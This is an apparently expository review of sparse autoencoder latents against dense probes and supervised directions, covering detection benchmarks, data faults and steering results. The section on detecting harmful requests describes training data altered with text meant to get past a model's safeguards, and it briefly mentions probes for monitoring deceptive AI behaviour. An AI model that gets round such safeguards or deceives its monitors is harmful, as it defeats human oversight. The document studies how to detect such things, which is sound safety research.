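To build a k-sparse probe, researchers usually rank latents by the difference in their average activation between positive and negative examples, keep the k latents with the largest differences, and fit a logistic classifier to their activations. When k is 1, the probe is a threshold on the activation of one latent.

Ranking latents by the difference in their average strength between positive and negative examples is quick, but it can place a worse detector above a better one. Suppose one latent's strength averages 21 on positive examples and 20 on negative ones, and follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4 in both groups. Another latent has a strength of 1 on half of the positive examples and 0 on everything else. The differences are 1 and 0.5, so the first latent ranks higher, but its AUC is about 0.57, compared with 0.75 for the second.

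Searching a large dictionary also produces false matches, as the tests with partly random autoencoders showed. If a statistical test wrongly accepts an unrelated latent 1% of the time, a search through 32,000 unrelated latents will turn up about 320 of them. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, tries to limit the share of false matches with a method called Model-X knockoffs. For each latent, the method generates an artificial twin that has the same correlations with the other latents but adds no information about the label. A classifier then receives the latents and their twins together. Let W be the size of a latent's weight minus the size of its twin's weight. The method accepts every latent with a W of at least t, where t is the smallest threshold that satisfies

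(1 + number of latents with W ≤ −t) / (number of latents with W ≥ t) ≤ 0.1

A latent unrelated to the concept is as likely to score below its twin as above it. The number of latents that score clearly below their twins therefore indicates how many score clearly above them by chance.

Enkhbayar tested the 512 most active latents of an autoencoder for Pythia-70M on 4,096 sentences from film reviews, each labelled positive or negative. The method accepted 129 latents, of which about 13 should be false matches. This guarantee depends on knowing how the latents' strengths are distributed. Enkhbayar assumes bell curves, which fit poorly when a latent is often exactly zero. Enkhbayar also goes too far in treating the 383 rejected latents as noise or spurious correlations, because the classifier may not use a relevant latent if another carries the same information. Searching only the most active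 latents may also miss a rare concept.

### A comparison on 113 tasks

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) compares k-sparse probes with ordinary classifiers on 113 yes-or-no tasks. The tasks range from easy ones, such as recognising a basketball player's name, to hard ones, such as telling whether a newspaper printed a headline on its front page. The k-sparse probes used 16 or 128 latents from the public Gemma Scope autoencoders, applied to activations from the language model Gemma 2 9B. The ordinary classifiers used the raw activations and included logistic regression, logistic regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, decision trees (XGBoost) and small neural networks.

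Kantamneni and colleagues use a "quiver of arrows" test to measure how much adding latents improves on a researcher's existing methods. For each task, they train all the ordinary methods, choose the one with the highest AUC on a validation set, and measure its AUC on separate test data. Then they add the k-sparse probes to the candidates and repeat the procedure. The change in test AUC is the gain from the autoencoder.

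With plenty of balanced data, the procedure chose a k-sparse probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and the overall result was slightly worse than when it had no autoencoder-based probes to choose from. Adding an option can worsen the result because a probe may score best on the validation data by luck. This puts the added k-sparse probes at some disadvantage, but they also did worse when the team compared the best probe of each kind directly.

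The team expected latents to be more useful in conditions that make it hard to train a dense probe, so they tested four:

- **Scarce data:** they trained on as few as 2 and at most 1,024 examples.
- **Class imbalance:** they varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%.
- **Label noise:** they flipped up to half of the labels.
- **Covariate shift:** they tested the probes on a different kind of text, such as a French translation of English examples.

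Latents gave no consistent advantage in any of them. The team repeated the first three tests and the plentiful-data test on Llama 3.1 8B and reached the same conclusion.

Subhash and Josh, the study's two lead authors, write in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that latents often looked better until they tried a stronger baseline or a stricter comparison. On some very noisy datasets, the k-sparse probe had the higher test AUC. But a researcher has to choose a method before seeing the test results, and the validation data did not reliably predict which method would do best. With only a handful of examples, most methods had a perfect validation score, so the choice was close to arbitrary. Their earlier post was more optimistic about latents, and they later added a note that their results had become "substantially more negative".

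One latent recognised mentions of a living room almost perfectly in English text, with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC was only 0.64 on French translations. When "living room" was translated into 15 languages, the latent was most active on the English phrase and completely inactive on the French one. It apparently tracked the English phrase more closely than the idea of a living room.

The team also considered whether the k-sparse probes had failed on unfamiliar text because some of their latents were irrelevant. GPT-4o described the latents, and another language model, o1, ranked them by how relevant their descriptions seemed. Removing the low-ranked latents improved performance on at least two of the three tasks, but the improvement was much smaller than the drop caused by the change of text. For "living room", the latent that o1 ranked first was the one that didn't work in French, so removing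 the others could not have solved the problem.

Newer autoencoder designs didn't clearly help either. The team tested eight designs from 2023 and 2024 on Gemma 2 2B and found a slight upward trend that was not statistically significant. Most of these designs were promoted mainly for better reconstruction, which did not clearly make their latents better at detecting concepts.

### Faults in the data

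The latents were more useful for checking the datasets. In one dataset of sentences labelled grammatical or ungrammatical, Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that seemed to respond to bad grammar, with an AUC of 0.76. Many of the sentences where the latent and the label didn't match, such as "He will can go", were plainly ungrammatical but labelled grammatical. The team then used three language models to relabel 1,000 sentences, and the majority label differed from the original for 25% of them.

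They trained classifiers on the original labels and tested them against the language models' labels. Overall, the single latent, a probe on 128 latents and logistic regression were about equally accurate. But on the wrongly labelled sentences, the single latent did best and logistic regression worst. This makes sense because the faulty labels could affect only the threshold for the single latent but thousands of weights for logistic regression.

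Another dataset contained texts by people and by ChatGPT. A latent that responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation separated the two with an AUC of 0.82. The ChatGPT texts were more likely to end in a full stop, while the human texts were more likely to end in a space. A classifier trained on this dataset could score well without learning anything about how ChatGPT writes. In three other datasets, where news was labelled by topic, a single latent had an AUC of about 0.99 because it tracked the length of the text.

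The team later found the faults in the grammar labels and the ChatGPT texts without using latents. The sentences labeled grammatical that logistic regression most confidently classified as ungrammatical also included clear errors. When the team ran the ChatGPT classifier on 2.8 million tokens of ordinary text, it was most active on punctuation.

Subhash and Josh still think latents made this work considerably easier, because public tools already show the texts that activate each latent. They also expect the method without latents to miss a misleading property that is only the second or third most important in a dataset. A dense probe merges everything it uses into one direction, while separate latents can show several influences at once. But researchers have to read the texts, because a latent's description can be wrong. One latent that detected Italian subjects with an AUC of 0.989 was described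 as "names of researchers and scientific authors".

### Combining evidence from many tokens

All these probes use the activation at the last token of a text, although the evidence for a concept may appear much earlier. In 2024, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic tried to detect biology-related misuse by taking each latent's highest strength anywhere in the text. A classifier trained on these maximum values did slightly better than one trained on raw activations.

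For the raw activations, they had taken the maximum of each coordinate separately. This is a weak baseline, because individual coordinates of the residual stream have no particular meaning. Kantamneni and colleagues built a stronger one that learns two directions, q and v. For the activation x(t) at each token t,

score = a(1) x(1)·v + a(2) x(2)·v + …

The direction v measures how strongly each token indicates the concept. The weights a(1), a(2) and so on add up to 1, and a token gets a higher weight if its activation lies further along q. The probe can therefore learn both which tokens to weight most and which direction indicates the concept.

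| Input from the latents | Competing methods | Share of datasets on which latents won |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
| Maximum over all tokens | Last token | 19.6% |
| Last token or maximum, whichever did better in validation | Last token or learned weighting, whichever did better in validation | 8.7% |

Much of the apparent advantage of latents came from looking at more tokens. A dense probe can do that too, either by learning how much weight to give each token or by scoring each token and keeping the highest score. In *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025) trained linear classifiers on activations from Llama 3.2 11B Vision Instruct and tested them on three text datasets. F1 scores were 0.21 to 0.45 with the last token, 0.28 to 0.52 with an average over tokens, and 0.45 to 0.70 with only the tokens that scored very high. Many tokens inside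 a passage about a concept scored no higher than unrelated text, so including them mostly added noise.

Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025) report a result more favourable to autoencoders in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*. They used all the latents instead of a few, combined them across tokens, and converted each strength to 1 or 0 depending on whether it exceeded a threshold. On safety-related datasets, this method beat probes on raw activations. However, Kantamneni and colleagues point out that those probes read only one token. When they added the conversion to 1 or 0 to their own multi-token tests, the results got worse.

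### Detecting harmful requests

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind chose a task on which they thought latents might outperform supervised probes. The task was to detect harmful user requests, including requests unlike any in the training data. The label depends only on what the user wants, so a harmful request counts as harmful even if the model refuses it.

The training data combined harmful requests from one dataset with harmless ones from another. The team altered some of the harmful requests by adding text meant to get around the model's safeguards. They also made harmless prompts that look harmful, for example by asking only for the word count of an alarming passage. The out-of-distribution test used different datasets and different versions of both techniques. There were 4,046 training examples, 1,014 validation examples and 3,850 out-of-distribution examples. All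 activations came from layer 20 of the instruction-following version of Gemma 2 9B.

| Probe | Training data | New examples of the same kind | Out of distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | AUC of 1.0 | AUC of 1.0 | AUC of 0.999 |
| About 20 latents | Nearly perfect | Nearly perfect | Clearly worse than dense |
| Best single latent | Much worse than dense | Worse than dense | Usually worse than dense, but close in some cases |

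A dense probe generalised better than a few latents, the opposite of what the team had predicted. They got similar results whether they chose the latents by average difference or with an L1-penalised classifier. Taking the maximum over tokens helped only slightly, perhaps because the model had already gathered the relevant information at the token that marks the end of the user's message.

One possible reason was that the autoencoders had been trained on too little chat. Google DeepMind had trained the original Gemma Scope autoencoders for this model on ordinary text formatted as user messages, without any of the model's own replies. Smith and colleagues therefore trained them further on real chat conversations. The best single latent improved a lot but closed only about half of its gap to the dense probe. Training new autoencoders on chat from the start did about as well. Neither resetting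 some latents before the extra training nor adding the harmful requests to the training text made a significant difference.

To see whether the autoencoders had thrown away relevant information, the team trained a dense probe on the reconstructions instead of the original activations. This table shows how much worse it did:

| Autoencoder | Training data | New examples of the same kind | Out of distribution |
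|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.00087 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| With extra chat training | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

The loss was tiny on familiar requests but more than 15 times as large out of distribution. If these are differences in AUC, like the study's main results, the original autoencoder raises the chance that a random harmless request scores higher than a random harmful one from about 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 20. The missing information was therefore hardly needed for the training data but mattered for unfamiliar requests. A researcher who checks an autoencoder only on familiar data could easily overlook the loss.

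The latents did help the team fix their data. In an early version, one of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless requests responded to question marks. The harmless dataset contained questions, while the harmful one contained only instructions. Other latents revealed differences in formatting, such as texts ending in brackets. The team removed these clues before training the probes for the main comparison, so the dense probe's near-perfect score partly depends on a clean-up that latents made possible. Smith and colleagues doubt they would have noticed the question marks using only linear probes, unless they had read through the data, but they acknowledge that Kantamneni and colleagues' method might have worked.

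They consider several explanations for the poor performance of the latents:

- "Harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few properties that the model represents, in which case even a perfect autoencoder would struggle.
- It may be such a combination, but the autoencoder may have learned the properties badly.
- Some of the properties may have no latent at all.
- The dictionary may represent misleading clues just as well as relevant properties, so limiting the number of latents offers no protection.

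Smith and colleagues suspect a mixture of these. The test on reconstructions suggests that missing information is part of the problem, but it can't show how large a part.

Smith and colleagues made fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority after this study. They say that the probing results alone would not have justified this, but other teams had found similar weaknesses on other tasks. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, had also found that linear probes detected such behaviour better than latents did. Smith and colleagues still recommend autoencoders for exploring data and investigating puzzling model behaviour, and some of the same researchers later released Gemma Scope 2.

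### Whether a perfect autoencoder would win

Even a perfect autoencoder might not do well on these tests. A comment under Subhash and Josh's post describes a hypothetical one that has a separate latent for every feature of the model and reconstructs activations without error. A concept may still combine many of those features. Suppose harmful requests fall into 40 equally common kinds, with a latent for each kind but none for "harmful". A probe with 16 latents recognises 16 kinds, or 40% of harmful requests, and does no better than chance on the rest, so its AUC is 0.70. A dense probe can add up the directions for all 40 kinds and, if they overlap little, recognise every one.

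The commenter also objects that Kantamneni and colleagues used the same layer for every task. Some concepts may have a clear direction only at another layer, in which case a dense probe can still combine many weak clues but a k-sparse probe cannot. A respondent agrees in principle but expects this to make little difference.

Neel Nanda, a co-author of both studies, discussed the wider question online with Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic. Nanda thought that a complete and clean decomposition into interpretable concepts should have done better. Marks objected that sparse probing tests whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts, not how well an autoencoder decomposes activations. In his view, such classifiers might not generalise better even with a perfect dictionary. He thinks a fairer test would have people choose which latents a probe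 may use, based on their understanding of those latents.

Smith and colleagues are themselves unsure, in hindsight, whether even an optimal autoencoder should beat a dense probe out of distribution. They still count the result against autoencoders as a practical tool, because people want to detect harmful requests and the latents did not isolate that concept, whatever the reason.

Both positions can be right, since an autoencoder can describe a model's features accurately without having a latent for the concept someone wants to detect. But latents showed little advantage in the tests closest to Marks's proposal. Kantamneni and colleagues gained little by removing latents with irrelevant descriptions, and when Smith and colleagues used latents to remove misleading clues from the data, the dense probe still performed better.

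### The same comparison in a protein model

*Probing and steering biology across Boltz-1* (Jedryszek, Xie and colleagues, August 2026) reports a similar comparison on a very different model, which predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and parts of it form coils called helices or flatter stretches called strands. Software can label these parts from a known or predicted structure, so the concepts are much better defined than "harmful intent".

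The team trained autoencoders with 2,048 latents on activations from 84,074 proteins. A dense probe detected helices with an F1 score of 0.85, compared with 0.73 for the best single latent. For strands, the scores were 0.82 and 0.51. Together, the latents kept most of the information. A probe on all of them recovered about 97% of the dense probe's F1 score in the main part of the model and about 82% in the part that generates the final structure.

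So the autoencoder had kept most of the information about helices and strands but spread it over several latents. This resembles the finding of Barin-Pacela and colleagues, who saw small differences between raw activations and autoencoder latents on eight text classification datasets. Using all the latents may lose little accuracy, but it also loses the main attraction of the method, which is being able to identify a single latent that stands for the concept.

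### How far to trust the benchmarks

Researchers often use SAEBench, a collection of standard tests for autoencoders, to decide which one to use. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, examined six of its measures. Two use k-sparse probes, one with five datasets and a newer version with the 113 from Kantamneni and colleagues. Two others test whether latents can isolate a concept:

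- **Spurious correlation removal** starts with a probe trained on biased data, for example data in which all doctors are men. It then switches off the latents most associated with the misleading property and measures how much of the bias disappears.
- **Targeted probe perturbation** switches off the latents that matter most to a probe for one concept, such as one profession. It then checks whether probes for related concepts suffer less damage.

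Chanin first ran each test five times on the same autoencoder, changing only the random choices in the test. The last column shows how far apart two autoencoders' scores must be for one run of each to be good evidence of a real difference.

| Test | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| One latent, 113 datasets | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| Five latents, 113 datasets | 0.800 | 0.008 |
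| One latent, 5 datasets | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 10 latents switched off | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 latents switched off | 0.094 | 0.083 |

For targeted probe perturbation, the required difference is almost as large as the score. The probing test with 113 datasets varies much less than the one with five.

Repeatable scores can still measure the wrong thing, so Chanin also trained 35 autoencoders on artificial activations made from 16,384 known features. The probing scores mostly rose and fell with the similarity between the learned directions and the true ones. For concepts that combined several features, some of them too rare for the dictionary to cover, the rank correlation was 0.82 with 16 latents. Spurious correlation removal did worse, giving 11 of the 35 trained autoencoders a higher score than one Chanin built from the true features.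 With 50 or more latents switched off, better autoencoders tended to get lower scores. On real activations, the scores for both tests that switch off latents fell during training when the tests switched off 500, as though training made the autoencoder worse.

These failures are a particular problem for anyone who wants to separate two concepts that usually occur together. Spurious correlation removal is meant to measure that separation, but Chanin recommends against using it.

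A high score on even the best probing test doesn't show that an autoencoder has learned the right dictionary. In the artificial data, probes on 16 latents were over 99% accurate at detecting single features for almost every trained autoencoder, yet the average similarity between learned and true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. The test also didn't reliably distinguish several versions of the same Matryoshka design. The trend across eight designs in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* should therefore be read with caution, since small real improvements may be hard to detect.

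Description scores can also mislead. Smith and colleagues point out that researchers usually average them over latents, so a latent that is active on one token in a million counts as much as one that is active on one in ten. An autoencoder could get a high average by having many latents for specific word pairs, even if a few incomprehensible latents did most of the reconstruction. Smith and colleagues recommend also reporting an average that weights each latent by how often it is active.

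The noise matters most when choosing between similar autoencoders. It is less likely to explain gaps as large as 0.82 versus 0.51 for strands, or the consistent lead of dense probes across so many tasks.

### What a probe costs

A researcher who has good labels and only wants to detect a concept should therefore start with a dense probe. It takes little compute to run, and Smith and colleagues suggest that AI companies could already use such probes to monitor their models for unsafe behaviour. It's still worth checking the most predictive latents to see what the probe might be learning from the labels. This check looks for faults in the data, so it can use an autoencoder for a different language model.

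The main drawback of supervised probes is that someone has to collect and check labels for each new concept. Labels can be wrong, as in the grammar dataset, or missing. Jedryszek and colleagues also tested their helix probe against a database that labels only regions biologists have studied experimentally. Its F1 score was 0.41, compared with 0.85 against complete labels. About 90% of the apparent false alarms were helices that the database had left unlabelled. From the lower score alone, a reader might have concluded that the model hardly represents helices.

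*Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) notes that a researcher can often describe the task in a prompt and ask the model directly, without labelled training data. But this requires extra computation every time the monitor runs, whereas a probe can reuse activations the model has already computed.

A probe detects only the concept in its labels. A probe for harmful requests won't reveal that the model distinguishes between curious and angry users, and someone has to think of that distinction before they can train a probe for it. An autoencoder takes much more work to train, but the same dictionary can then be searched for many concepts.

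Finally, an accurate probe doesn't prove that the model uses the direction the probe found. Jedryszek and colleagues had a direction that identified strands with an F1 score of 0.78 on held-out proteins. If the model used this direction to place strands, adding it to the activations should have produced more of them. The team tried this at 13 layers, and the share of strands never rose by more than 0.3 percentage points. Similar edits with directions for helices and for coil (the parts that are neither helix nor strand) did change the predicted structure. The team suspects that the model stores the information it needs for strands in separate activations that describe pairs of amino acids, which the edits could not reach.

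## Changing behaviour: latents against supervised directions

A direction can detect a concept well and still be useless for changing what a model does, as with the direction for strands in the protein model. Suppose two coordinates of an activation are both 1 for French texts and 0 for all others, but later layers use only the first. A probe on the second coordinate classifies every text correctly, but editing that coordinate has no effect on the output.

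A poor detector can also be a good tool for control. A latent's encoder determines when it is active, but researchers use its decoder direction to change the model's behaviour. In the earlier example of absorption, the "animal" latent was inactive on 95 of the 100 texts that mention an animal. Its decoder direction was still exactly the model's direction for "animal", so adding it to an activation would add that concept. Turning the latent off on a text about dogs would do nothing, because it is already inactive there.

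Control, unlike detection, also requires changing one attribute without changing others. For example, someone who edits the country that a model associates with a city usually wants the language it associates with that city to stay the same.

### Editing an activation through a latent

Suppose a latent has strength z on the activation x, and its decoder direction is d. Setting the strength to a new value c changes the activation to

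x + (c − z)d

To remove the latent, researchers set c to 0. To swap a value between two inputs, they set c to the latent's strength on the other input. They can also add the direction regardless of the latent's current strength, which gives x + αmd and works even if the latent is inactive. Here m is a typical scale for the latent, such as its highest observed strength, and α is a factor the researcher chooses.

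All these formulas start from the original activation, so they keep the reconstruction error. Starting from the reconstruction instead would drop it. The table shows both approaches for a single latent with direction (0.6, 0.8) and the activation (1.6, 1.3). The latent's strength is 2, so the reconstruction is (1.2, 1.6) and the error is (0.4, −0.3).

| Edit | New strength | Result with the error | Result without the error |
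|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | (1.6, 1.3) | (1.2, 1.6) |
| Set the strength to 3 | 3 | (2.2, 2.1) | (1.8, 2.4) |
| Remove the latent | 0 | (0.4, −0.3) | (0, 0) |
| Add 3 times the direction | 5 | (3.4, 3.7) | (3.0, 4.0) |
| Swap with an input where the strength is 0.5 | 0.5 | (0.7, 0.1) | (0.3, 0.4) |

Dropping the reconstruction error changes the activation even without an edit, and this can badly degrade the model's performance, as Gao and colleagues found when they put reconstructions into GPT-4. Keeping the error avoids this problem but also keeps any part of the concept that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. If a researcher removes a latent for "harmful request" and the model still refuses, that remaining part may be the reason.

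### Difference of class means

The simplest supervised alternative to a latent is the difference of means from the first section, which is the average activation for texts with the concept minus the average for texts without it. Adding this difference to an activation pushes the model towards the concept, and subtracting it pushes the model away.

The choice of texts determines what the direction contains. In the earlier example, "legal" was the direction (1, 0), "formal" was (0, 1), and 98 of every 99 legal texts were also formal. The average activation for legal texts is therefore (1, 0.99). If the comparison texts are neither legal nor formal, their average is (0, 0) and the difference is (1, 0.99), which adds both concepts. If the comparison texts are wedding invitations, which are formal but not legal, their average is (0, 1) and the difference is (1, −0.01), which is almost purely "legal".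 A researcher who knows that the direction mixes two concepts can correct this by choosing different texts, without retraining anything.

A concept with many possible values, such as a person's name, needs one direction for each value. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) compute the direction for "John" as the average activation over sentences with John minus the average over all sentences. To change John to Mary, they subtract John's direction and add Mary's. This works well if the concepts vary independently in the data. Otherwise, they recommend fitting all the directions together by linear regression.

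### Distributed alignment search

Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns directions from their effect on the model's answers. Take the prompt "Paris is on the continent of", and suppose a researcher wants the directions that carry a city's continent:

1. The researcher writes down a simple causal model of the task. Here, the answer depends on the city's continent and not on its language.
2. The researcher pairs the prompt with one about another city, such as Tokyo, and works out what should happen. Swapping in Tokyo's continent should change the answer to "Asia". Swapping in Tokyo's language should leave it at "Europe".
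3. DAS starts with a few random directions at right angles to each other. It runs the model on both prompts and replaces the first activation's position along these directions with the second activation's position.
4. Training adjusts the directions until the model gives the expected answer as often as possible.

For a single direction r of length 1, with x for the first activation and y for the second, the edited activation is

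x + (r·y − r·x)r

If DAS uses several directions, each adds one such term. The intervention is equivalent to rotating the coordinate axes, replacing the first few coordinates with those from another input, and rotating back. A rotation loses no information, so DAS has no reconstruction error.

DAS needs more than labels, because it requires pairs of inputs and the correct outcome for each swap. It also trains on the same kind of test used to evaluate it, so it should do well. Researchers therefore often treat its performance as an upper limit for unsupervised methods.

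### Swapping names in GPT-2 Small

Makelov and colleagues compared latents with class means on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which GPT-2 Small should complete with "Mary". The properties that matter are the recipient's name, the giver's name, and which of the two comes first. Earlier research had identified the attention heads that handle this task, so the team knew where to make edits.

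To change one property, they also ran the model on a second sentence in which that property differed. They counted an edit as successful if it led to the same next word as inserting the activation from the second sentence.

With the autoencoders, they changed only a small number of latents. They searched for the latents to remove from the first activation, and those to add from the second, that would bring the first as close as possible to the second. They could choose different latents for each sentence, so no latent had to match "the recipient is John". They edited the original activations because editing reconstructions gave worse results.

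They also measured how much of the reconstruction each edit removed. Without this check, an autoencoder could score well with a separate latent for every combination of names and order, about 100,000 in all. Exchanging one latent for another would then change the recipient, but it would also overwrite the giver and the order.

The preprint, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), concluded that autoencoders fell short of supervised directions. The published version is more favourable because it adds newer designs:

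| Directions | Training data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Class means | Labelled sentences from the task | Over 80% agreement with the correct edit |
| ReLU autoencoder with an L1 penalty | Unlabelled sentences from the task | Clearly worse than class means |
| Gated and TopK autoencoders | Unlabelled sentences from the task | Close to class means, especially TopK |
| ReLU autoencoder with an L1 penalty | Ordinary web text | Worse still, often needing changes to 32 or more latents |

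TopK's good results came under favourable conditions. The autoencoders were trained only on sentences of this one type, and the team set k to 3, the number of properties they already knew about. The search for latents also used the activation that the edit was meant to match. Results were somewhat worse when the team instead chose latents by how well each one detected the relevant name or order.

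A smaller experiment comes closer to how people use public dictionaries. Makelov and colleagues took a language model trained on simple children's stories and trained TopK autoencoders on the same stories. The prompts described a child who loves an animal and a sport, and ended with "So [name] really loved both". The team changed only the animal and checked whether the model ranked the new one above the other five animals in the dataset.

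With class means, it did so 73% of the time, compared with 77% when they inserted the activation from a prompt containing the new animal. The model still ranked the correct sport first 83% of the time, down from 86% without an edit, so the change barely affected the other concept. Exchanging up to eight latents had a smaller effect than using the class means.

### Two concepts that the autoencoders handled badly

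One attention head in GPT-2 Small uses both the recipient's name and the giver's name. Removing either has about the same effect on the model's preference between the two names. But the directions for recipients are slightly longer than those for givers, and the autoencoders learned almost only the recipient directions.

Makelov and colleagues trained autoencoders of many sizes and with many penalties on this head's activations. With the best settings, about 85% of the names had a latent that detected them as recipients reasonably well, with an F1 score of at least 0.5. For givers, the figure never exceeded 10%. When the team shortened the recipient directions, the autoencoders found more givers. The loss measures squared distances, so longer directions contribute more to it even when both concepts affect the model's answer equally.

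The same autoencoders split the order of the names, which has only two values, into ten or more latents. Each latent was active on a small group of sentences with no obvious common theme. Makelov and colleagues reproduced this in a toy model with only one concept, which had two values.

In the toy model, each activation has 100 coordinates. A coin toss picks one of two centres, μ or −μ, each at distance 2 from zero, and random noise with a variance of 1 is added to every coordinate. From a human point of view, an ideal autoencoder would have two latents, one for each centre. When Makelov and colleagues trained an autoencoder with exactly two latents, it learned roughly this solution for penalties λ between 1 and 3.

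They then built an untrained autoencoder with 1,000 latents. They drew its encoder directions at random from the same distribution as the activations and tuned only their overall scale. For every penalty they tried, this autoencoder had a lower total loss than the best two-latent solution. More data would not change the ranking, since the comparison uses estimates of the loss with unlimited data. The autoencoders they trained with many latents also used many of them.

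The average squared length of an activation is 104, of which 4 comes from the centre and 100 from the noise. Two latents along μ and −μ can reconstruct only the part on that line, which accounts for 5 of the 104, so 99 remains as error. Spare latents can reduce this error by fitting noise. An autoencoder that has them therefore moves away from the two-latent solution, even though the concept is simple and clearly visible in the data.

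### Cities, multiple choice and arithmetic

Results from a single task don't show whether latents would do better on others. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, compared latents from the public Gemma Scope and Llama Scope autoencoders with supervised directions on several tasks and models.

One task comes from RAVEL, a 2024 benchmark by Huang and colleagues about facts that models associate with cities. An edit must change one of a city's country, continent or language without changing the other two. Half of the questions are about the edited property, and the other half are about something else. An edit that does nothing gets roughly half of the questions right, and so does one that overwrites everything.

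In the multiple-choice task, a prompt might say that a box is brown and then list four colours, each with a letter. Mueller and colleagues suppose that the model first works out the position of the right answer and then retrieves its letter. If so, swapping in the position from another prompt should make the model give the letter at that position in the original prompt. In the arithmetic task, they looked for a variable that records whether to carry a one when adding two numbers.

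DAS learned new directions for each concept. Mueller and colleagues trained a mask to select which latents to swap, and did the same for the plain coordinates of the activation, which they call neurons. Mask training used the same pairs of inputs as DAS, so the latents also benefited from supervision. The table gives the percentage of correct answers after a swap, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets.

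| Concept and model | DAS | Selected neurons | Selected latents | Whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent, Gemma 2 2B | 75 (85) | 66 (71) | 64 (72) | 48 (62) |
| Country, Gemma 2 2B | 57 (67) | 53 (65) | 49 (56) | 49 (57) |
| Language, Gemma 2 2B | 62 (70) | 54 (58) | 53 (59) | 45 (56) |
| Answer position, Gemma 2 2B | 77 (93) | 63 (84) | 51 (65) | 44 (77) |
| Answer position, Llama 3.1 8B | 77 (91) | 66 (73) | 58 (65) | 46 (68) |
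| Carrying a one, Llama 3.1 8B | 54 (65) | 47 (58) | 38 (55) | 35 (45) |

Mueller and colleagues made 16 such comparisons between latents and neurons, including some on school science questions. The layer average was 1 to 14 points lower for latents than for neurons in all 16. DAS scored higher than neurons in 15. The exception was the variable for carrying a one in Gemma 2 2B, where every method scored at about chance, perhaps because the model has no such variable or doesn't store it as a direction.

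DAS's lead is expected, given how it is trained. The comparison with neurons is stronger evidence against autoencoders, because both used the same selection method and there is no particular reason to expect the coordinates of the residual stream to be meaningful. But a mask can select many coordinates at once, so its success doesn't show that any one of them has a clear meaning. Latents may also have done worse because of the reconstruction error, which can't be swapped no matter which latents are selected.

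Even DAS separated some concepts poorly. It averaged 57% for a city's country, only slightly better than doing nothing. Makelov and colleagues raise a more general concern about tests that use facts about cities, including one that Chaudhary and Geiger ran on autoencoders for GPT-2 Small in 2024. People naturally treat these facts as distinct categories, but the model may not store them separately. If it doesn't, a failure to change one fact without changing the others reveals little about the quality of the dictionary.

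### Steering open-ended text

Swapping needs tasks with a known correct answer. Many uses of steering don't have one, such as making a chatbot more formal or getting it to mention cake. AxBench, a benchmark that Wu and colleagues published in 2025, covers this case. A language model reads each steered response and gives it 0, 1 or 2 points on three questions: whether the concept is present, whether the response follows the instruction, and whether it is fluent. The steering score is the harmonic mean:

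score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

where C, I and F are the points for concept, instruction and fluency. A response with 2, 1 and 1 points scores 1.2. If any of the three is 0, the score is 0, so a response that repeats "cake" endlessly gets nothing for mentioning the concept.

Autoencoders did poorly against simple steering methods on AxBench, which Mueller and colleagues see as consistent with their own results. Some supporters of autoencoders respond that earlier tests used the wrong latents. Arad and colleagues argued this in 2025 and presented a way to choose latents by their effect on the output. They find the words that a latent's decoder direction should promote, amplify the latent, and measure how much more likely and more highly ranked those words become.

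Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, propose a different selection method. They amplify a latent and measure the change in −log p, where p is the probability of the most likely next token. If p rises from 0.5 to 0.9, this number falls from 0.69 to 0.11. They keep latents that cause a large change in either direction. These are the average steering scores, out of a maximum of 2:

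| Choice of latents | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Method of Arad and colleagues | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Method of Wang and colleagues | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

Choosing better latents clearly helps. Wang and colleagues report a 52.52% improvement over the older method, but they calculated this by subtracting the older method's percentage gain over no selection from their own method's. Relative to the older method's scores, the average gain in their table is about 30%. They also tried several groups of latents for each autoencoder and reported the best, which may make the gain look larger than it would be on new latents.

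These results are less useful if the concept is fixed in advance. The concepts in this test are descriptions of the autoencoder's own latents, so every concept has a latent. Selection then discards the latents that steer badly, together with their concepts. A latent that steers well towards another concept doesn't help someone who wants to steer towards formality. The study also doesn't include difference of means or any other supervised direction, so it can't show whether the selected latents would now beat one.

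### Clear descriptions and useful directions

Wang and colleagues mainly asked whether autoencoders with easily described latents are also better for steering. They trained 90 autoencoders with about 16,000 latents each, covering three language models, five designs and six levels of sparsity. To score an autoencoder's interpretability, they gave a language model descriptions of 1,000 latents and averaged its accuracy in predicting which passages would activate them. For the autoencoder's steering score, they averaged the scores of 100 randomly chosen latents.

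They compared the two rankings with Kendall's coefficient. For each of the 4,005 pairs of autoencoders, they checked whether the more interpretable one also steered better. The coefficient is 1 if this is true of every pair, 0 if it is true of half, and −1 if it is true of none. The result was 0.30, so the rankings agreed on about 65% of pairs.

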